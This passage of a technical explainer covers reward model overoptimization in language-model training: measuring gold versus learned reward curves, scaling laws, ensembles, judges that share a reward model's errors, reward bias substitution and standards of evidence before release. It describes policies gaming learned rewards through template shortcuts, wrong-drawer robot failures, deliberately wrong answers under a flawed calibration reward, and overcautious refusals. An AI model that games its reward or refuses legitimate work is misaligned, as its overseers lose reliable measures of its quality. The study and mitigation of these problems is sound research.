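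## Measuring what happens as optimization increases

Inspecting a reward model can suggest which flaws a policy might exploit. Developers get more direct evidence by optimizing against the reward model in steps and checking the answers at each step with a judge that plays no part in the optimization. If the judge's scores start to fall while the learned reward keeps rising, the developers have found overoptimization and know roughly where it begins.

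### Running the test

The developer sets aside a few hundred prompts, has the reference policy answer them, and records the average score from the reward model and from the judge. Then the optimization begins, either with best-of-N on larger and larger batches or with reinforcement learning, saving a copy of the policy at regular intervals. At each step, the reward model and the judge both score new answers to the same prompts. The developer subtracts the starting averages, so that both curves begin at zero, and plots them against

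d = √KL

where KL is the divergence from the reference policy. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance.

A developer can measure best-of-N for different values of N by drawing one large pool of answers per prompt and averaging over all the batches of size N that the pool contains. For N = 2, a pool of four answers contains six possible pairs. The answer with the highest learned reward is selected from three of them, the second-highest from two and the third-highest from one, so the judge's scores for those answers get weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6.

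Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Rubric Dropout* on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy, though they plotted training steps instead of d. GPT-4o mini supplied the reward by grading each of the policy's answers to medical questions against a rubric. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of prompts, using rubrics written by physicians. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the score GPT-4o mini gave climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak. Claude cost 20 times as much per token, so the team could afford it for periodic checks but not for every training answer.

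The size of the gap between the judges is hard to interpret, because GPT-4o mini may just grade more leniently. The downturn is better evidence, because a judge that is always 10 points too strict lowers its whole curve but can't turn a rising curve into a falling one. A judge whose errors change as the policy changes could do that, so Yang and colleagues also looked at which criteria GPT-4o mini wrongly passed. Those errors pointed to template-like shortcuts in the answers.

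### Gold reward models and the two curves

Much of this method comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgments at every step would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs and optimized a policy against each model.

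As d increased, the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gain over the reference policy:

best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method. Larger reward models had smaller values of β. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to N = 60,000, and the prediction held. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting policy.

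To use the best-of-N curve, a developer converts N into KL divergence with the upper bound log N − (N − 1)/N, then takes the square root to get d. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain d(1 − 0.2d) is largest at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or an N of about 1,400. The gain returns to zero at d = 5.

| N | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
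| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| About 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| About 200 billion | 25.00 | 5.00 | 0 |

On this curve, best-of-16 reaches almost 80% of the maximum gain, and by best-of-60,000 the gain has fallen only 7% from its maximum. Best-of-N would lose the whole gain only at 200 billion answers per prompt, which no one will sample.

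Reinforcement learning can go much further. With α = 1 and β = 0.4 in its formula, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), which is about 4.5, or 20 nats. The gain falls to zero at d = 12.2, or about 148 nats. A long run with a weak KL penalty, or none, can reach that distance. Some PPO runs in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) passed 150 nats.

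The upper bound on KL for best-of-N can be far above the true value. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives the example of a prompt with two equally likely answers. The most that selection can do is always return the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N becomes. At N = 1,000, the bound is 5.9 nats. For prompts with few plausible answers, using the bound as the KL value therefore places points too far to the right on a plot.

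### Why the gold score falls

Random noise in the learned reward is enough to make it rise faster than the true reward as optimization increases. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward and the noise are normally distributed. If the noise has a third of the variance of the true reward, then the true reward rises on average by three-quarters as much as the learned reward, and it keeps rising however far optimization goes.

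The judge's score falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as optimization changes the answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. It learns to reward length, and optimization then produces answers so long that more length no longer helps. They think errors on unfamiliar answers account for most of β. A gap between the curves shows that the reward model is noisy, which is normal, but a downturn in the judge's curve is a reason to stop optimizing.

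### How much optimization the preference data can support

More preference data should allow more optimization, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model. Every possible answer has a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. The developer has M comparisons and can move the policy an average of K nats from the reference policy. The average true reward can then rise by at most

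σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The reference policy does not select answers by reward, so the rewards of its answers follow the original bell curve, which has standard deviation σ. Raising their average by Δ requires a KL divergence from the reference policy of at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats, so a divergence of K nats can raise the average by at most σ√(2K).

The limit from M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so the best guess for its reward is the average. Even perfect use of the labels can therefore do no better than picking the best of about 2pM answers. The best of n draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean, which gives the second limit.

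Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that come within a factor of about √2 of the bound when K and M are large. Random errors in the labels don't change the form of the result.

The bound implies that K should increase by the same amount as log(pM). A smaller K wastes information in the labels, and a larger one adds risk without raising the limit. Nobody knows p for a real product, so a developer can't calculate a stopping point from the formula alone, but can use it to update one they have already measured. Ten times as many comparisons add log 10, or about 2.3 nats, to K. For best-of-N, KL is close to log N − 1, so N can also grow tenfold.

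The extra data buy little. If p is 0.001, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from 2.9 standard deviations to 3.6.

To test the formula, the team had a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. They used each reward model to select among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, recorded the highest average gold score across values of N, and fitted curves to these peaks. For the smallest reward model with error-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

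This is strong evidence that the benefit of more comparisons shrinks quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Over this range of M, √(log M) and log M have almost the same shape, and the tests did not distinguish them for the smallest reward model. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fits explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation. The fits also concern the height of the peak, so they don't test the advice about K. The team selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool, an idealized version of reinforcement learning, and has not yet tried human preferences or trained a policy.

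### Choosing where to stop

A developer with a measured curve can keep the checkpoint with the highest judge score. That score will be slightly too high because the developer picked the highest of many noisy scores, so the judge should score the checkpoint again on new prompts.

A KL penalty may have no more effect than stopping the run early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty let the policy reach a higher learned reward at a given distance from the reference policy but did not improve the gold score at that distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A strong penalty can also stop a policy's improvement too soon. When Raychev and colleagues trained creative-writing policies by direct preference optimization, lowering the penalty coefficient β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from under 400 to above 1,100.

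Collecting new labels during training can move the peak. Suppose the developer divides a run into k equal parts and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. Gao and colleagues calculate that this adds β · d · log k to the final gain if α and β stay the same and the distances for the parts add up to d, but they did not test these assumptions. In the reinforcement learning example above, using two parts instead of one would raise the gain at d = 4.5 from 1.8 to about 3.0. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs no new labels and instead uses the policy's internal activations to update a small part of the reward model during training.

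### The same decline without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with direct preference optimization, even though it doesn't train a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using direct preference optimization and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of the KL coefficient β for each method. They measured how often GPT-4 judged the trained model's summary better than one from the dataset.

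Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs did best after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to decline almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, showed little or no decline under IPO. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

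This probably happens because the training objective doesn't constrain the probability of answers that appear in no preference pair, so probability can shift to those answers, some of which are bad. The implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs did little to predict the problem, since models of the same size with more accurate implicit rewards did not write better summaries.

### What ensembles changed

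Another response to overoptimization is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose five reward models score an answer 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2. The mean is 2, which still looks good. A worst-case rule uses the lowest score, −2. An uncertainty-weighted rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. The variance here is 4, so with a multiplier of 0.5 the reward is 0.

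Coste and colleagues tested these rules with five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and in some experiments the researchers deliberately made 25% of them wrong. With best-of-N, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization, even at N = 12,500, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty twenty times as large, which also limited the policy's improvement. Producing and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip.

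Ensembles did less well when the labels came from people. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked best when their members came from different pretraining runs, but even these members shared some errors. Taking a lower score when members disagree does not correct the errors they share. In one experiment, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Three of the ensemble's members each had the same effect when used alone.

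*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result on grade-school math problems, where an answer key supplies the true reward. Using several language models as judges made the reward smoother during training than using one. Late in the run, the combined reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The policy had evidently found wrong answers that several judges scored highly.

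### Judges that share the reward model's errors

A gold reward model can share errors with the reward model it is checking. If both overrate flattery, both scores will rise as the policy learns to flatter, and the test will show no overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this when they used two judges. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the reward models under test. The other was PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data. During reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's judgments showed more of a decline than the larger reward model's, so a developer who relied on the larger reward model would have underestimated the problem.

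Gold scores can also be plainly wrong. Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-N selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At N = 10, it selected the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At N = 100, it selected a sentence about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. At N = 30,000, it selected a description of potholes, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The smooth curves appear only when researchers average over many prompts, and averaging doesn't remove errors that the gold model makes consistently.

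A high gold score can also hide a loss of variety. In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, 94% of the stories from the checkpoint that their gold judge rated highest began with the same line. A judge that is given two stories at a time cannot detect this repetition.

Developers can reduce the risk by using judges from different model families, trained on different data, and by reading some of the answers themselves. If one judge's curve turns down and another's doesn't, developers should read the answers that the judges score differently before deciding which judge to trust.

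### The cost of human judgments

Human raters are less likely than a related reward model to share the errors of the reward model being tested, but they cost more and their judgments are noisy. Suppose the policy's answers beat the reference policy's 60% of the time at the peak and 56% later in training. With 500 comparisons at each checkpoint, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so the 4-point decline would be easy to miss.

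Labeling errors make a difference in win rate between two checkpoints harder to detect. If people choose the wrong answer 25% of the time, win rates of 60% and 56% become 55% and 53%, and the difference shrinks from 4 points to 2. The developer would need nearly 5,000 comparisons per checkpoint just to bring the margin of error on that difference down to 2 points.

Comparing the two checkpoints directly with each other takes about 2,400 comparisons for a margin of error of 2 points, instead of 9,500. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the earlier checkpoint should win about 54% of the time, or 52% with the noisy labels. A developer could use an inexpensive judge to find the likely peak and then pay people to compare that checkpoint with the last one.

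### Why distance is a poor measure of damage

Two policies can be equally far from the starting policy but differ greatly in the harm they do. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer that scores images of the attempt. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the researchers instead used the simulator's record of task completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6. Policies trained on Robometer ended up about as far from the starting policy in KL divergence as policies trained on rewards that did not cause the problem.

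Average success never fell here, so plotting it alone would not have revealed the problem. Most of the starting policy's failures made little progress and earned low scores, but opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and earned a high score. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. On a real robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2%. Developers can catch this by plotting the rate of each serious kind of failure alongside average success.

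In theory, the learned reward can also be very wrong even when the KL divergence is very small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows. Suppose the chance that an answer's score is too high by more than t is 1/t². Errors above 10,000 then occur in one answer out of 100 million. A policy that writes such an answer once in every thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average learned reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.01 nats, and the true reward may not improve at all.

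The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them, and the available evidence suggests real reward models are less extreme. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger one scored highly. A policy that produced the best of this text 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the reference policy, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. But a search can miss rare high-scoring failures, and two reward models from before 2025 are weak evidence about current ones.

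KL divergence is also unsuitable for comparing optimization methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with PPO used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, and that its score began to fall at a higher KL. A developer who finds a safe KL limit for best-of-N therefore can't use the same limit for PPO. The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the learned reward, although PPO still reached a higher peak.

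### Beyond the tested range

A developer usually has to optimize past the peak of a curve to know where it is, because measurements from the early part can fit very different predictions about the rest. Suppose a developer tests best-of-N only up to N = 6, or about d = 1. In that range, the formula with α = 1 and β = 0.2 differs by at most 0.013 from the one with α = 0.95 and β = 0.15. Yet the first peaks at N = 1,400 and the second at about 60,000. Gao and colleagues' successful prediction started from measurements up to N = 1,000, on prompts and models like those they predicted.

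Developers also need a new curve for each new reference policy, because d measures distance from that policy. Evidence is mixed on whether the peak depends on policy size. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked near training step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter one near step 130. These results may be compatible, since larger policies could cover the same distance in fewer steps. But in that experiment, a developer who copied the smaller policy's number of steps would have trained the larger one well past its peak.

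More capable policies may also fail in ways that earlier curves don't predict. Gao and colleagues note that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they advise caution in applying their results to policies that could.

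## Checking that a corrected bias has not moved elsewhere

When a test exposes a bias, developers usually correct the reward model and run the test again. If the bias no longer appears, the trained policy may behave better, or it may exploit a different flaw in the reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, examines how developers can tell which has happened.

### How removing one bias can strengthen another

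Suppose a reward model overrates both long answers and confident ones. Adding a caveat to an answer raises its score by 0.4 points for the extra length and lowers it by 0.3 for sounding unsure. The net gain is 0.1 points, so full optimization at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of including the caveat by about 7. The developers then remove the reward for length. The caveat now lowers the score by 0.3 points, and optimization divides its odds by about 400. Answers get shorter, as intended, but they also get more confident, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

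Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. It happens only when a reward model responds to several correlated features, which is common. For example, language models tend to write longer answers when they are unsure, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalize expressions of doubt.

Developers correct biases in several ways. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, ODIN, that splits the reward into a quality score and a length score and discards the length score before training the policy. Lamparth and colleagues base their analysis on a simpler correction:

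r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − g · f(x, y)

Here f measures the unwanted feature, such as length, and g is how much the score rises with f when the other listed features stay the same. Developers estimate g by regression on the audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and answers they use to test the reward model. If they repeat the regression on the same data after the correction, the coefficient for f is zero by construction. The zero shows that the arithmetic was done correctly, but it is not evidence about the policy-induced distribution, the answers a policy writes after training on the corrected reward r′.

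### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy optimized against the original reward model with one optimized against the corrected version, using the same reference policy and the same β for both. They judge the correction by how the two policies differ in average true reward and whether they also differ in the average of any other spurious feature.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
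|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong, or because the feature carried real information about quality, as length does when longer answers are more complete.

The outcome can also depend on the audit distribution used to estimate g. People and language-model judges respond differently to length, so a correction may succeed when fitted to one group's labels but fail when fitted to the other's.

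### Why a fixed test set cannot separate them

Lamparth and colleagues prove that four of these outcomes (success, success with side effects, harmful substitution and overcorrection) can produce identical results on the audit distribution. This holds for any score computed from that distribution, even if evaluators know the true reward of every answer in it. Such scores include ranking accuracy, as well as distances such as EPIC and STARC when evaluators compute them on a fixed test set. The regret bounds that come with those distances remain true, but they are the same in all four cases.

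The proof describes each answer by three numbers, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The learned reward is their sum, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction removes length from the learned reward. In the audit distribution, the three numbers are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. All of this is the same in the four cases, so each test gives the same score in all four.

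The cases differ only in the reference policy. Its answers also have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on each number, but length may be correlated with confidence or quality. If the reward is a weighted sum with weights c, the optimized policy keeps the reference policy's covariance matrix Σ, and its averages move to

Σc / β

With β = 1, the uncorrected reward raises average quality to 1 plus the correlation between length and quality, because increasing length also changes quality. After the correction, average quality is exactly 1. The same calculation works for confidence.

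| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Confidence, uncorrected → corrected | True reward, uncorrected → corrected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | Overcorrection |

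The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence, which makes confidence fall. The table uses −0.5 to show the more worrying case, in which confidence rises. The outcomes have the same names in both cases because the definitions count a change in either direction, so "substitution" can include a spurious feature becoming less common.

All four corrected policies end with the same average confidence and quality. The cases differ in how the policy would have turned out without the correction, so developers can't classify a correction unless they also optimize a policy against the uncorrected reward model.

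The theorem holds only if the audit distribution differs from the reference policy's distribution of answers, as it does in most benchmarks. If developers audit answers sampled from the reference policy and know β, they can reweight those answers to estimate what either optimized policy would do. The estimate is unreliable when optimization favors answers that the reference policy rarely produces.

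### What measurements are enough

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that evaluators can always identify the outcome if, for both optimized policies, they know the average true reward and the average of every listed spurious feature. The proof is short because these averages define the outcomes. Its conditions are hard to meet because someone has to list the relevant spurious features beforehand and find a way to measure the true reward.

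Measurements are noisy, so evaluators have to treat changes within the margin of error as no change. Even then, if they track ten unaffected features with independent tests at 95% confidence, they have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Lamparth and colleagues accept such false alarms to miss fewer real substitutions. Averages can also hide changes that cancel out.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

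To see whether substitution happens in ordinary training, the researchers used GRPO to train Llama policies with 3 billion parameters against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer and trained four policies at each λ value of 0, 4 and 8.

They then tested the policies on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and 1,000 from TriviaQA, where the policy writes its own answer. For TriviaQA, each policy also stated how likely its answer was to be correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answers matched the answer key.

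| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens and left MMLU accuracy essentially unchanged, but TriviaQA accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41 while stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have approved the penalty. Sycophancy (last row) showed no clear trend.

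The runs without a penalty left TriviaQA accuracy and confidence near their starting values, so the damage came from the penalty rather than from reinforcement learning alone. In other settings, reinforcement learning alone can do similar damage. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training a Qwen model only on whether its answers were correct raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A developer who had added a correction to that run, without an uncorrected run for comparison, might have blamed the correction for the increase.

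The loss of accuracy is better established than the explanation for it. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 points and higher confidence for only 4. The researchers did not test whether the reward model favored the more confident answers among those the policies wrote, or whether refusals became more common. The result might be mostly overcorrection with a small rise in confidence, though the penalty failed either way. The interval for TriviaQA accuracy from the four runs at λ = 8 is also wide, from 0.29 to 0.52, and the experiment covered only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

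Sycophancy did not change here, but it could in another product. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore favor endorsement. Beigi and colleagues, however, found that a policy trained to exploit a reward for verbosity also became more sycophantic. Developers can't predict from these results whether their own policy will become more or less sycophantic, so they have to measure it.

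### Re-testing two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two corrections for length bias on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had studied. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fits a curve relating score to length across many prompts, then subtracts that curve from the scores. Fein and colleagues' method removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's last layer.

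For each prompt, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers, and each reward model picked the best one, with and without the corrections. The table shows the average correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt in AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. It also shows how often a judge preferred the corrected model's choice to the uncorrected model's, adjusted for length.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | Win rate (%) | After removing the direction | Win rate (%) |
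|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4 | 0.005 | 54.4 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7 | −0.011 | 46.2 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1 | 0.087 | 51.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2 | 0.032 | 51.7 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2 | 0.041 | 51.8 |

Calibration worked very well by the measure it targets. When the researchers pooled answers to all the prompts, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, calibration reversed the correlation for all three Skywork models and strengthened the Allen Institute model's existing preference for shorter answers. On grade-school math problems, it instead left all five reward models with a preference for longer answers. The Allen Institute model's accuracy on these problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

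A length correction fitted to answers pooled across prompts can create a bias among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones compared in best-of-N sampling. Suppose essay questions get long answers and high scores, arithmetic questions get short answers and low scores, and length has no effect on score among answers to the same question. Subtracting the overall trend between length and score would then give the shorter of two equally good essays a higher score.

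Fein and colleagues' correction did better, improving the selected AlpacaEval answers for four of the five reward models. But Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers, so the comparison is not independent. They also left the strength of the rival calibration at 1, as in its original implementation, although its developers had reported the best RewardBench results at around 1.4. Most of the differences in win rate are small. The re-tests did not track other spurious features, so where the answers got worse, they don't show whether the cause was substitution or overcorrection.

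### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases and found none with enough evidence to establish success by their definition. In five of the works, including the two re-tested corrections, the estimated true reward fell in at least one setting. In another of the five, adding a length penalty to direct preference optimization cut the share of summaries that GPT-4 rated above the dataset's own from about 56% to 45%.

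Twelve more works reported better policies but did not track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the true reward after optimization. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's answers, even though a length correction is likely to affect it.

Some of the twelve corrections may have worked without moving the bias elsewhere, even though evidence of this is missing. Theory can't replace that evidence. Ng and colleagues prove that their method recovers the intended reward under assumptions about what causes people's preferences, but preference data can't confirm those assumptions.

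These measurements are still necessary when a method corrects several features at once. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* corrects five features together, but all five are matters of style, so optimization could still shift to exploiting a bias toward confidence or sycophancy.

### Steps for checking a correction

Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations lead to a procedure that developers can follow before relying on a corrected reward model.

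1. List the spurious features to track, including at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy. Choose an answer key or judge to estimate the true reward, and make sure it played no part in designing the correction.
2. Optimize against the original and corrected reward models, using the same prompts and settings. Best-of-N is the cheapest option, and a short reinforcement learning run applies more pressure.
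3. Repeat the comparison with a second reference policy from a different lineage, such as a Qwen model if the first was a Llama model. Report the two sets of results separately, since an average could hide a failure.
4. Report the change in the estimated true reward and in every listed feature, with intervals that reflect variation between prompts and between training runs.
5. Report the standard deviation of the reward model's scores on a fixed set of answers before and after the correction.

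A correction that shrinks a reward model's scores has the same effect on training as raising β, the weight on the KL penalty. The policy stays closer to its starting point, so its biases may shrink only because optimization is weaker. To check this, developers can rescale the corrected scores to their original standard deviation and train again. Ranking accuracy and best-of-N can't reveal the problem because they depend only on the order of the scores, which shrinking doesn't change.

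If the true reward falls, developers should also try weaker versions of the correction, subtracting a quarter, half and three-quarters of g · f. If one of these beats the uncorrected reward model, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information, and the developers need a different correction.

Evaluators who measure a policy's confidence should report AUROC as well as calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A policy that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so this policy's AUROC is 50%. In the length-penalty experiment, AUROC fell from 72% to 65%.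 *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training that reduced calibration error without improving AUROC, because the model still gave the same few high confidence values.

If a developer finds overconfidence and tries to correct it, the correction needs the same checks. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that some rewards for calibration encourage wrong answers. Suppose the only reward is minus the squared gap between stated confidence and the result, where the result is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A policy that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence earns −0.24 on average. It could earn 0, the maximum, by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. Adding one point for each correct answer fixes this, because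 the honest policy then earns 0.36 on average, while deliberately answering wrongly still earns 0.

### What these checks can miss

If a correction passes this check, it has caused no detectable change in the listed features. Optimization may still have moved to a feature that isn't on the list, possibly one as unexpected as OpenAI's goblins.

The estimate of the true reward can also miss a loss. The measure may be too narrow, as MMLU alone would have been in the length-penalty experiment, or the judge may make the same errors as the reward model.

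Nobody has measured how often corrections lead to substitution. The theorem proves that audit scores can hide it, but the proof uses four reference policies constructed for that purpose. Outside the length-penalty experiment, the evidence is only suggestive. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found that stopping an image classifier from using one misleading cue made it rely more on another. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three language models with a length penalty and found that quality still declined late in training, as the models became overcautious and refused too often. They gave examples of the refusals but did not compare the refusal rate with that of a policy trained without the penalty.

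## Standards of proof and the decision to release

A developer who has run all these tests will have mixed results and must still decide how much evidence is enough for release. Researchers have proposed several standards, which differ mainly in what a developer must already know to apply them.

### Six standards

| Standard | Who proposes it | What it needs | What a pass supports | Typical false pass |
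|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark threshold | Malik and colleagues, as a screen | Labeled answers to new prompts | Moving on to a trial run | A top scorer built on a different model from the policy |
| Regret bound | Gleave and colleagues; Skalse and colleagues | The intended reward in computable form | A limit on how much true reward optimization can lose | A small distance on data that leave out the flaw |
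| ε-alignment test | Brown and colleagues | A rational system that shares its reward features with the tester | Near-optimal behavior in every state, up to a stated error rate | A reward for some feature that no question contains |
| Survival of adversarial search | Bukharin and colleagues; Tamber and colleagues | A search method, a budget and an independent judge | Failures are hard to find by this method at this budget | A bias that the judge shares |
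| Causal internal account | Zhang and colleagues, with SARM; Fein and colleagues | Access to the network, and edits that test the account | A named feature does or does not move the score | A feature with the wrong label |
| Measured behavior after optimization | *Reward Bias Substitution* | Optimized policies, an estimate of true reward and a list of features | No detectable harm on the listed features | A change in a feature that nobody listed |

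Of these kinds of evidence, benchmark results and studies of a reward model's internals have the loosest standards of proof. Malik and colleagues offer their benchmark only as a guide to choosing reward models, and researchers who study the internals have mostly done so to find and fix flaws rather than to certify that none remain.

Only the regret bound and the ε-alignment test cover behavior that nobody has observed. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can build the test environments may need only two to verify alignment across an infinite family of environments. Two can be enough because the tester can infer from a rational system's choices what it will do everywhere else, but this inference doesn't hold for a language model.

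Brown and colleagues' definition of exact alignment requires that every policy that is optimal under the learned reward is also optimal under the intended one. They also show why it isn't enough for the right policy to be optimal under the learned reward. If a reward model gave every answer a score of zero, the right policy would be optimal, but so would every other policy.

Developers of language models mostly have to rely on the other four standards, all of which are more useful for rejecting a reward model than for approving one. They can start with the tests that take the fewest resources and stop if they find a serious failure. If nothing fails, they still need an argument that connects the results to a particular use.

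### Safety cases

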